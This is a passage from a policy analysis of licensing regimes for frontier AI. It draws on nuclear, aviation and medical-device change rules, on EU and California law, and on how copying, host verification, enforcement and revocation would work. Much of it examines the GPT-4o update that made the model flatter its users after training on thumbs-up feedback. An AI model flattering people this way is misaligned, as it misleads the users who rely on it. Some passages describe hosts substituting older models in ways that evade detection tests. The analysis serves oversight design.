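Even the inspectors find the rule difficult. One with more than ten years' experience told the auditors about having to consult the original rulemaking documents to work out what "more than minimal" meant. The audit followed an expensive failure at San Onofre in California, where the operator had concluded that the overall design of its new steam generators didn't need an amendment. In January 2012 a tube in one of them leaked. Inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes, and neither reactor ran again. Because of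 the operator's conclusion, the design never went through a full review, though that review might have missed the flaw too.

Whether GPT-4o's update would have needed approval depends on what the model's safety analysis covered. If OpenAI had listed harm to vulnerable users as a type of accident, an update that made such harm more likely would have needed approval. If the analysis covered only weapons and hacking, the update could still have met the fifth criterion, but only if somebody at OpenAI had recognized the new danger. OpenAI expected a "fairly subtle update," so its staff would probably have decided that it didn't need approval. But some expert testers had said before launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off, and with a written evaluation on file, an inspector could have asked why the company overruled them.

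The NRC now wants to relax section 50.59. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the agency proposed in July 2026 to let plants use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal, and to let them change their evaluation methods if they have an acceptable program for checking the new ones. The agency's chairman hoped the commission would have a final version to review around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Plants and the NRC could use risk estimates to settle some arguments about the word "minimal," and reactor engineers can base those estimates on decades of equipment failures. AI developers have almost no comparable data on the harms that a frontier license would be meant to prevent.

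The NRC's new Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations has two features that would suit AI better. One of its change rules, *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*, covers changes to organizations as well as to equipment and procedures. A similar condition in a developer license could apply when a company dissolved the committee that reviews launches. Part 53 also limits how far a plant can reduce its "defense in depth" without approval. Defense in depth means having several independent protections, so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster. An AI company that removed one of its two filters would reduce its defense in depth even if the remaining filter passed every test.

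### Minor and major changes to aircraft

The FAA starts with a simpler distinction, between minor and major changes to an aircraft's design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and major otherwise. A company can get a minor change approved under a method the FAA has accepted, before it sends the agency any supporting data. For a major change, the company must submit the data, show that the altered design and everything it affects meet the rules, and certify that it has complied.

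Some major changes also count as significant, and the company then generally has to meet today's safety rules instead of those that applied to the original design. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification are no longer valid. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires a new certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again. This threshold is high enough that the FAA approved the 737 MAX as a change to a type certificate from 1967.

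The aviation rules handle accumulated changes better than section 50.59 does. The FAA decides whether a change is significant by considering it together with all previous relevant changes to the design. A nuclear plant's operator compares each change with a safety report that already includes the earlier ones, so ten minimal increases in risk could in principle add up to a large one that the NRC never reviewed. An AI developer that updates a model every few weeks could unintentionally accumulate a large increase in the same way. Its regulator would do better to compare each update with the last version that somebody outside the company examined.

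The aviation rules also classify a change in more than one way. A new engine part might be minor for airworthiness but still require extra work because it could make the aircraft louder. An AI regulator could likewise treat an update as minor for hacking risk but major for users' mental health, and ask specialists to review only the mental health effects.

GPT-4o's update would probably have counted as a major change. The way a chatbot treats its users is about the closest thing it has to an operational characteristic, and users noticed the difference within days. But the FAA approves a major change when the company shows that it meets existing requirements. OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery. If the regulator had also lacked one, it would have examined the same encouraging results and approved the update a few weeks later.

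### The FDA's approval of planned changes

Congress took a different approach in December 2022, three months after the FDA's precertification pilot for software companies ended, by letting the FDA approve predetermined change control plans for medical devices. The manufacturer submits the plan, which describes future changes, with its application for the device. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but it can make the changes listed in an approved plan without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

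FDA guidance finalized in December 2024 recommends that a plan for AI software have three parts. The company first describes the specific modifications it expects to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, including the scores the new version must reach. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks. A company that sells software for finding lung tumors could plan to retrain it on images from another brand of scanner. Under that plan, the company could release the new version only if it found at least as many tumors as the old one, with no more false alarms.

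The guidance also calls for an assessment of how the changes interact and what their combined effect is. GPT-4o's problem came from such a combination. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like agreement. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

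But OpenAI did test the combined version. Its automated tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting those results over the experts who had tried the model. An FDA-style plan might well have led to the same mistake, because a company that promises in advance to release whatever passes certain tests gives its experts' doubts no formal role. A plan that included a test for flattery, or let an expert's objection pause a release, would have been more likely to prevent it. OpenAI has since said it will add such tests and block launches based on experts' judgments, and a regulator could write both promises into a plan.

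Advance approval is harder for a general-purpose model than for a tumor detector, which has one job and a short list of likely improvements. Nobody can list every ability that a frontier model might gain from an update. A plan could instead set limits, for example by allowing any update that leaves the filters in place and keeps the model's hacking score below a stated ceiling. The company would need permission only for changes that break the limits. This seems the most useful idea in the FDA's system for AI, although it depends on a hacking test that the regulator trusts.

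### One third of the original compute

The EU's AI Act doesn't define how much modification turns a general-purpose model into a new one, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), another company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

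California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar rule but with fixed thresholds. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created another covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million (*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, Bullock and colleagues, 2024). The European and Californian compute thresholds are nearly equal for an original model trained with 10²⁶ operations. For one trained with 10²⁷, the European threshold is about 11 times as high, so the European rule leaves the most room to modify the largest models.

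The rule is easy to apply, but compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that developers in 2025 used 10 to 20 percent of their training compute on the stages after the initial training on huge amounts of text, including the methods that taught models to reason at length. Another company could have repeated all of those later stages on somebody else's model and still used less than a third of the original compute. The share was expected to grow, so this may no longer be true of the newest models.

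The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything the original provider does to a model after its main training run counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. OpenAI could have used half as much compute on the April update as on GPT-4o's original training without creating a new model under EU law. The developer's duties still continue for as long as the model is on the market.

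For the most capable models, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds detail to those duties. A developer that signs it prepares a model report for the Commission's AI Office, describing the model, its risks and the reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. More training, new tools or more computing time per answer can do that. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version to customers. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

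The code thus covers most of the changes that a checksum misses. However, the developer decides whether its own reasons still hold, and the AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it. GPT-4o's update in April 2025 came before the EU's rules for these models took effect, but the code would probably not have affected it even if it had applied. Signatories must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Flattery is closest to harmful manipulation, but the code is concerned with people who deliberately use a model to manipulate large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to please its users, and the model did so more than OpenAI intended.

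### "Substantially modified" models in California

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified," but it requires each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act also uses the phrase "substantially modified."

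Letting companies define a "substantial modification" has some merit, since they understand their models better than legislators do and can revise their criteria when training methods change. But two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it. The company with the looser definition would also avoid some work and embarrassment. Colorado's SB 205, a 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, focuses on modifications that create new risks of discrimination, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*. A frontier law could similarly define a substantial modification as one that raises a named risk, which would leave less of the definition up to companies.

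SB 53 would almost certainly not have covered the April update, because it deals with catastrophic risks and GPT-4o may not have reached its compute threshold. A report published on the day of release wouldn't have stopped the update anyway, though it might have helped users understand what they were seeing. OpenAI hadn't announced the update proactively and later admitted that its release notes gave too little detail.

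It would be unfair to dismiss these rules for missing flattery, since a frontier license would not exist mainly to prevent it. The April update is still a useful test because OpenAI misjudged in good faith how important its own change was. Most change rules rely on the company to make that judgment, and a company could make the same mistake with an update that made a model much better at hacking. OpenAI listed among its lessons that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch," which counts against any rule that allows small changes without new permission.

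### Five launches in 111 days

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 between June 9 and September 28, 2026, at intervals of 45, 39, 21 and 6 days. Fable 5's system card is the source for the first launch, and coverage by 9to5Mac, Reuters and others is the source for the rest.

The table shows when each model would have been approved if it had needed approval and Anthropic had applied on its actual launch date. It gives dates for a 30-day review, which matches the limit on early government access in the June 2026 executive order, and for a 90-day review, which matches the limit in the order's earlier draft. A regulator with one team would review the models in order, while one with enough staff could review them in parallel.

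| Model | Application | 30 days, one at a time | 30 days, in parallel | 90 days, one at a time | 90 days, in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 9 | July 9 | July 9 | September 7 | September 7 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | August 23 | August 23 | December 6 | October 22 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | October 1 | October 1 | March 6, 2027 | November 30 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | October 31 | October 22 | June 4, 2027 | December 21 |
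| Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | November 30 | October 28 | September 2, 2027 | December 27 |

A single team could barely keep up with 30-day reviews until September, when three applications arrived within four weeks. Sonnet 5.5 would wait 63 days. With 90-day reviews, it would wait 339 days, and Anthropic would surely have withdrawn some of the older applications by then, wasting whatever time the team had spent on them. Reviewing applications in parallel would limit each delay to 90 days, but Fable 5 would be approved six days after Fable 5.1 was ready to replace it.

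The calculation is a little unfair to the regulator, because Anthropic could have applied earlier and let the government test each model at the same time as Anthropic's own staff. That would shorten the delay without reducing the regulator's work. If six companies each launched a model about every 28 days, the regulator would have about 19 reviews open at any time if each took 90 days, and six or seven if each took 30.

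Nuclear licensing schedules would be far too slow for frontier AI. Under a rule that the NRC published in November 2026, a contested application to amend a license will usually follow a 12-month schedule, K&L Gates reports. A single team that took a year to review each of the five Claude models would finish in June 2031. The NRC can take that long partly because few changes need its approval under the criteria in section 50.59.

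A good rule for which updates need a full review would help more than a larger staff. Suppose that Fable 5 and Opus 5 each got a full 30-day review, and that the three later models needed only a seven-day comparison with models the regulator already knew. Even a single team would then approve Sonnet 5.5 on October 6, eight days after the application. The regulator would have to check that each of the three was a modest change, because companies choose version numbers partly for marketing.

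Reviewers would also have to assess updates made between named launches. Between May 2024 and the end of April 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. At 30 days each, their reviews would have taken 150 days for one model from one company. If the April 27 repair had needed the same review, OpenAI would have had to leave the flattering instructions in place until May 27 or switch the model off. A change rule should therefore let a company return to an approved version or strengthen a safeguard immediately and explain afterwards. It should be stricter about new versions that a company merely describes as safer, because an update with a safety fix can also include any other change.

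### Whether company reports avoid the definition

Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulating the company removes much of the need to decide which updates require new permission. They point out that developers can make a powerful system by fine-tuning, combining or scaffolding models they already have. Requiring full disclosure after every small change would be unworkable, and any general definition of a "new" model could easily miss the changes that matter.

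They would have companies report at regular intervals instead. Each report would state whether the company had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. A company might also have to report between those dates if it decided to do something likely to substantially increase a model's abilities or the risk of severe harm. It wouldn't matter whether the company called this a new model, a changed model or a new system, because, they write, "nothing of legal significance turns on drawing the boundaries between different models."

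The company still has to decide which changes are substantial enough to report between the regular dates, and prompt notice of many important updates would depend on that decision. With quarterly reports, four of the five Claude launches would have fallen between the end of June and the end of September. Unless Anthropic had reported Opus 5 separately, the model would have been on sale for 68 days before a regular report covered it. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to make a subtle change, so it would have had no reason to file a special report. The regular report would have arrived at the end of June 2025, two months after OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

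Ball and Ramakrishnan's version is still better than a definition of a new model, because it focuses on what a change does. A company that gave an old model unrestricted internet access would have to consider reporting it, even if the model kept its old name. The effects of a change are still hard to predict and measure, as they acknowledge. Section 50.59 and the EU's code have the same difficulty.

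Uncertainty about whether a change is substantial matters more for a license than for a duty to report. A company that is unsure can send in a report, and at worst it has usually filed an unnecessary document. If it needs permission, it has to stop and wait, and it breaks the law if it wrongly decides to go ahead. Vague wording would push careful companies to apply for almost every change, while bolder ones could use it to justify hardly ever applying. A licensing law would therefore need criteria at least as specific as the eight for reactors, preferably tied to test scores, and a quick way to get an official answer in doubtful cases.

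Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest a rule that needs no such judgment. Companies would have to keep an up-to-date model spec, a public document describing how a model should behave, that covers every model they offer to the public. The duty is continuous, so nobody has to decide whether an update counts as a new model. A license could go further and require the company to follow its spec. OpenAI's spec already discouraged flattery in April 2025. Under such a license, the company would have been in breach from the first day of the rollout, however small it thought the update was, but it would still have depended on its users to notice the problem.

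## What each license controls once a model is copied

Copying a model costs almost nothing, and whoever makes the copy may work for the developer, a cloud company, a rival or a criminal gang. A license still has some effect on the copy if it places duties on someone who controls the copy and whom the government can find.

### Five kinds of copying

A developer that serves a popular model runs many identical replicas on its own servers and adds more when demand rises. A developer license, a model approval and a deployment permit all work in this case, because the developer can switch off every replica and compare checksums to confirm that each one matches the approved weights. The checksum comparison does most of what a production certificate does for aircraft.

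When a cloud company runs the model for its own customers, responsibility is less clear. Both the developer and the cloud company can switch the model off, and each may assume that the other is watching for misuse. A developer license binds only the developer, which would have to pass its duties on to the cloud company by contract. A model approval still describes the weights accurately, but it doesn't make anyone at the cloud company responsible unless its conditions cover hosts. A deployment permit fits better because it can name the host, and the regulator can ask before granting it who runs the filters and who responds to an alert at night.

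Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with servers can offer the model to customers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks as possible hosts. Withdrawing the developer's license would not recall the weights, though the regulator could refuse to let the developer publish its next model, as far as free-speech law allowed. Model approval has to happen before publication to be effective. The approval remains accurate for unmodified copies, but further training can weaken a model's safeguards, and most modified copies would fall below the thresholds for being treated as new models. A deployment permit can bind companies that host the model openly, but it can hardly bind somebody who runs it at home.

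Someone who steals a model's weights won't apply for a license, but a developer license can require the developer to guard the weights before a theft and report one quickly. That duty would have mattered in 2024, when no company met the third of RAND's five security levels, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. After a theft, a host that could lose its permit has a reason to refuse the stolen model, if it can recognize it. A list of forbidden checksums wouldn't be enough to identify the model, because changing a single number in the weights changes the checksum.

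A rival can also imitate a model without its weights by sending it a large number of questions and training another model on the answers, which developers call distillation. Stanford researchers did this on a small scale with Alpaca, using training examples generated by an OpenAI model. The new model has its own weights, so the original's approval doesn't cover it, and the imitator needs approval only if the new model meets the trigger. The original developer can act only while the rival is still asking questions, so a license or permit could require the developer to check who its customers are and cut off accounts that appear to be harvesting answers.

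| Kind of copy | Who can still act | Developer license | Model approval | Deployment permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas on the developer's servers | Developer | Binds the developer | Covers every exact copy | Binds the developer |
| Copies at a cloud partner | Developer and host | Binds the developer, and the host only through a contract | Covers exact copies but may not bind the host | Can bind both |
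| Published weights | Known hosts and business users | Affects only the developer's later releases | Settles whether to publish; doesn't cover modified copies | Can bind known hosts |
| Stolen weights | Developer before the theft, hosts afterwards | Can require security and prompt reporting | Binds nobody who holds the copy | Gives honest hosts a reason to refuse it |
| Imitation | Original developer, and the imitator if the law covers it | Can require the original developer to watch for harvesting | The new model needs its own approval if it meets the trigger | Can limit who may send questions |

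The Manhattan Institute reports that the leading American laboratories want an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The institute would grant it to laboratories that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would reduce theft and distillation but encourage people to copy the published models, though each model would be tested before its weights became public.

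### Whether a host runs the approved model

A host can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights less precisely, or by quietly substituting a smaller one. Customers see only the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to detect such changes from the answers alone and applies it to 31 commercial endpoints, each offering one of four Llama models through one company's API.

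The auditor runs Meta's published weights as a reference and sends the same 25 prompts to the reference and the endpoint, asking for ten answers to each. In the main test, each prompt was the start of a Wikipedia passage for the model to continue. A language model gives varied answers to one prompt, so two honest copies will rarely produce identical text. The test instead measures how similar the answers are, by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. Call the average similarity between two reference answers *R*, between two of the host's answers *H*, and between a reference answer and a host's answer *C*. The estimated distance between the two models is then

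*R* + *H* − 2*C*.

If the host and the reference are running the same model, the host's answers resemble the reference's answers about as closely as they resemble each other, so the distance between the two sets is close to zero. The auditor compares that distance with the distances that arise by chance between two batches of answers from the reference.

In trials with models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked, the test detected a median of 77 percent of the differences. It also usually detected a model they had fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples.

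They made the test more lenient for the commercial endpoints. An endpoint failed only if, in at least five of ten tests, it differed from both the full-precision and half-precision versions of Meta's weights. They also tested the two smaller models on programming and general instructions. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, while chance alone would have produced fewer than one failure. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. One of Perplexity's was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Azure, Deepinfra, Anyscale and Together had no failures. (Liang co-founded Together, which the paper discloses.) Each test of an endpoint cost at most 93 cents.

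This was in the summer of 2024, and the hosts may well have changed since. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the 2024 test to three "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to offer well-known models. At one reseller, the answers sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official models' answers on mathematics and science questions.

But a difference doesn't prove that a host has swapped the model. Some of the 11 failures in 2024 may have come from undisclosed settings, and *AgentProv* (2026) reports that text-based tests wrongly flag honest hosts that add their own system instructions. *AgentProv* instead compares which tools the model chooses, and it told apart all 630 pairs of model versions in its evaluation.

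*API-TAIL* (2026), a study by TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for such settings. It calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look out of place. On 26 ordinary endpoints for two open-weight models, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 7 percent. The researchers also simulated a host that sent one request in ten to a different model. With 200 requests, they caught the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. When they adapted the 2024 test and set it to tolerate honest variation, it caught none of the main substitutions.

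Even so, API-TAIL almost always missed one substitution that would matter to a regulator, the replacement of a model with its previous version. When the previous version was served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, the test never detected it if it handled one request in ten, and detected it only 7 percent of the time if it handled one in four. A host could therefore serve part of its traffic with an older version, perhaps one with a known flaw.

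These methods could help a regulator inspect hosts cheaply, but they are the wrong test if the danger comes from missing safeguards. A host running exactly the approved weights could pass even if it left out the separate filter for questions about weapons, while a host that added strict safety instructions could fail. The regulator would also need to test the safeguards and have a reference copy of any closed model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that other researchers have proposed hardware attestation, in which a chip produces evidence of what software it is running, because comparing outputs has weaknesses.

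### The objection that nobody could enforce a license

Licensing is easiest to enforce against hosts with offices and paying customers. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that malicious developers can ignore a licensing law and train their own models. To stop them, a government would have to monitor the data centers where training happens. But training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so the government would have to monitor ever smaller amounts of computing, in more and more countries. They think licensing might delay the problem by "a few years", after which too many people could afford to train such a model for anyone to police them.

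Their examples date from 2023. Training Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, took 384 chips and 60 days, and they put the cost at less than $1 million. At the hourly prices they quote, it would be between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, though bulk buyers pay less. They also note that training an image classifier of fixed quality became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. If language models followed the same trend, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in about eight and a half years.

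Kapoor and Narayanan also expect licensing to worsen some risks by leaving only a handful of companies able to build the best models. When thousands of apps depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit all of them, and a job applicant it rates badly may be rejected everywhere. They would prefer a variety of universities, companies and charities to develop and test frontier models.

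The argument about cost is strong for any fixed level of danger. If a model can help somebody make a weapon in 2026, an equally capable one will still be able to in 2034, when far more people can afford to train it. The argument is weaker against a license that covers only the most advanced models, because the newest abilities have so far remained expensive. In 2024 Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars soon, which only a few companies can afford. He concedes that better algorithms, or methods for spreading training across many sites, would weaken his case.

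People who ignore the law are a problem for every licensing system, including the one for drivers. A frontier license could still work if those people had trouble getting computing power, customers or chips, and there are proposals to limit access to each.

### Licensing data centers and hosts

A data-center license would apply to whoever owns the machines. Microsoft and ControlAI proposed one, and Belfield describes how oversight might grow stricter in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually wait for approval. Auditors would receive anonymous reports on how the largest data centers were using their chips. They could also send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a late response might mean that a chip was busy with an unreported training run. As an incentive, governments would let only compliant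 developers accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

Parts of this once existed in the United States. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required reports on frontier training runs, large data centers and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, but the next administration rescinded it. The government does control some rented computing through export rules. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centers that rent capacity to Chinese companies, and that Zhipu AI has allegedly delayed models as a result. If that is true, controls on data centers can slow a developer that is beyond the reach of American licensing.

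Auditors looking for enormous training runs can catch training more easily than use, because they would probably never notice one criminal running a stolen model on a few machines.

A license for hosts would regulate use more directly. Anyone offering a powerful model to the public, including an open-weight model someone else trained, would have to show that they run the approved version, keep the required safeguards on and respond to reports of misuse. Most people can't run the largest open models themselves. Gao and colleagues observed in 2024 that most users of Llama's largest version had to go through a host, so a license for hosts could cover a large share of ordinary use.

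Regulators would have to license many hosts. TokenRhythm found at least 36 endpoints for two mid-sized models on a single marketplace. If American hosts had to add safeguards that annoyed their customers, some customers would move to hosts abroad. No American law requires hosts to have a license, though China's filing rules for public services come close to requiring one.

### Registered models and chips with expiry dates

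Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, would make buyers do some of the checking. In 2023, she and two colleagues proposed that developers register their most advanced models with a national registry before deploying them in the country. Developers would confidentially disclose how much compute and data they had used, what tests they had run and what they knew about the model's abilities and risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard, so the system would ordinarily be a registry rather than a licensing scheme.

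Businesses that bought access to a model would face penalties if they failed to check that it was registered, much as employers do if they don't check that a new worker may legally work. The check could run automatically with every request. If the registry suspended a model, law-abiding customers would have to stop using it within minutes, which is why Hadfield calls suspension an "off-switch".

Buyers are often easier to find than sellers, and a foreign developer that wanted American customers would have to register. But the system depends on customers who want to obey the law. It would do little to stop a gang from using stolen weights, and a host could register a modified copy under a new name. Hadfield leaves open whether a business would have to check a model it downloaded and used only internally. If checking were constant, hospitals and banks would also need to know what to do when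 the registry's computers went down.

Hadfield notes that the United States, unlike China, has no registration system specifically for AI. New York's new register covers frontier developers but not their models.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building enforcement into the chips. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor could block large computations run without an unexpired license. It might also require a software update every three months and block the chip if the update didn't arrive. Opening the case would erase the chip's secret keys and might permanently disable the chip.

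The same processor could encrypt a model's weights so that only certain chips could decrypt them. A thief who copied the file couldn't run the model without one of those chips. Only this proposal would deal directly with stolen weights, but it would have to protect them from the start of training. It wouldn't affect weights already published or chips made without the extra processor, and it wouldn't stop a rival from copying the model's answers.

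With a three-month update cycle, a chip could keep running for up to three months after its owner lost permission. Petrie and colleagues would let regulators shorten the cycle, but this would make honest owners more dependent on the body that issued the updates. That body, or anyone who hacked it, could switch off a large part of an economy. The design would therefore let a group of countries share control, and its software would be public so that anyone could inspect it.

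This was a research design in April 2025. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security. They also thought it could govern only frontier AI.

| Control | Whom it would bind | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center license | Owners of large computing facilities | Designs, and US export rules on renting capacity to Chinese companies |
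| Host license | Companies that run models for others | A design in the United States; filings for public services in China |
| Model registration with checks by buyers | Developers and business customers | A design in the United States; China registers algorithms and chatbots |
| Chip that needs a current license | Owners of new AI chips | A design; some AI chips could already encrypt their work in 2025 |

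### How long controls on the leaders can delay everyone else

Even if the United States licensed its leading developers and they all obeyed, a dangerous ability that they kept from the public would spread once a developer elsewhere matched it and published the weights. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reported in *Open-weight models* in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measures the lag with an index that combines many tests into one score. The open models were 8 points behind on this index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

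A four-month lag leaves little time for long reviews. If a 90-day review delayed an American model but not its foreign competitors, the model would reach the public only about a month before an open-weight equivalent. After a 30-day review, its lead would be about three months.

The estimate of the lag is uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on the index in April, but Epoch AI says its true score could be anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below the score of GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old, and the top is above the score of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. The range probably overstates the uncertainty about the lag, because an error in the index would tend to raise or lower rival models' scores together. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months.

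A general index is also a poor guide to particular dangers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, in April. The model was about eight months behind the frontier on CAISI's (2026) tests, some of which were not public, but only about two months behind on the figures DeepSeek chose to report. It scored 90 percent on a public science exam, close to GPT-5.5's 96 percent, but solved only about 32 percent of a set of hacking problems, compared with GPT-5.5's 71 percent. CAISI ran the model itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores, so poor hosting doesn't explain the gap.

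Kimi K3 caused similar confusion in July. It ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular comparison of chatbots, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead had collapsed. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that it was much worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

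| Source | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, on a general index | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine sets of tests | 8 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | GLM-5.3, on hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3 | 93 days |

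On December 3 Raschka also put Amazon's Ergo model 177 days behind. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 177 days earlier, on June 9, and Fable 5.1 93 days earlier, on September 1. If those were the models he compared, open-weight models had caught up with Fable 5 on his measure within six months of the government forcing it offline. They had not necessarily caught up at hacking, which was what worried the government. Kimi K3.1 Pro compared less favorably on another general index reported by Tom's Hardware, scoring 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

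The lag depends partly on the controls themselves. Many people believe that Chinese laboratories have made much of their progress by distilling American models, although several of the laboratories deny it. If they do rely on distillation, delaying an American release or limiting who may use the model would delay them too. According to Tom's Hardware, better defenses against distillation and tighter rules on rented chips could stretch the lag to nine months. Estimates based on release dates also leave out the time a company spends with a finished model before launching it, so competitors may be further behind the best unreleased model than behind the best released one. That would give regulators a little more time if they learn about the unreleased model early.

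A copied model can be useful without matching the frontier. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Likewise, once a published model is good enough for a particular attack, the attacker doesn't need a better one.

A license for the leading companies can delay public access to a new ability by perhaps four to eight months, if a developer outside the government's control trails them by the usual time. Kapoor and Narayanan's "few years" looks optimistic for the first such developer, but may be about right for people with $1 million to spend.

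Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating companies may not be enough once dangerous abilities spread, and they write that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They doubt that strict limits on possessing or using such models would work without close cooperation between countries, particularly if the limits had no end date. They also expect defenders of critical infrastructure to need frontier models of their own. The June 2026 executive order's plan for early access fits this approach, but a rural hospital would have only a few months to fix whatever the model found.

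## Refusing, suspending and withdrawing a license

A license means little unless the regulator can refuse it or take it away. The scope of the license determines how much stops when the regulator does either.

| License withdrawn | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Developer license | The company's training, testing and internal use of frontier models, and its hosting of them if the license covers that | Copies at other lawful hosts and copies people have downloaded |
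| Model approval | One model, at every company that lawfully offers it | The developer's other models and its research |
| Deployment permit | One service, or one group of users or set of tools within it | The same model in other services |

Refusing a license does less damage than suspending or withdrawing one, because nobody depends yet on a model that hasn't been released. In January 2022 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license a small reactor planned by the startup Oklo, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents. Oklo could apply again, and nobody was relying on the reactor for electricity yet.

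Suspending a model approval would be more like grounding an airliner. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, U.S. airlines could not fly it for 20 months, but Boeing could keep building the 787. The June 2026 action similarly named only Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's two newest models.

Withdrawing a developer license would be far more drastic, and the law would have to settle what happens to the models already on sale. A company barred from working on frontier models could hardly keep repairing their safeguards, but switching the models off would punish customers who did nothing wrong.

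### Penalties that a regulator would use

If a regulator shut down ChatGPT, many of its hundreds of millions of users would complain within hours, and so would members of Congress. OpenAI would know this, so it might not take the threat of losing its license seriously. Suppose a company would lose $10 billion if it lost its license, but puts the chance of that at one in 200. The threat then has an expected cost of $50 million. A $500 million fine that the company thinks it has a 50% chance of paying has an expected cost of $250 million, five times as much.

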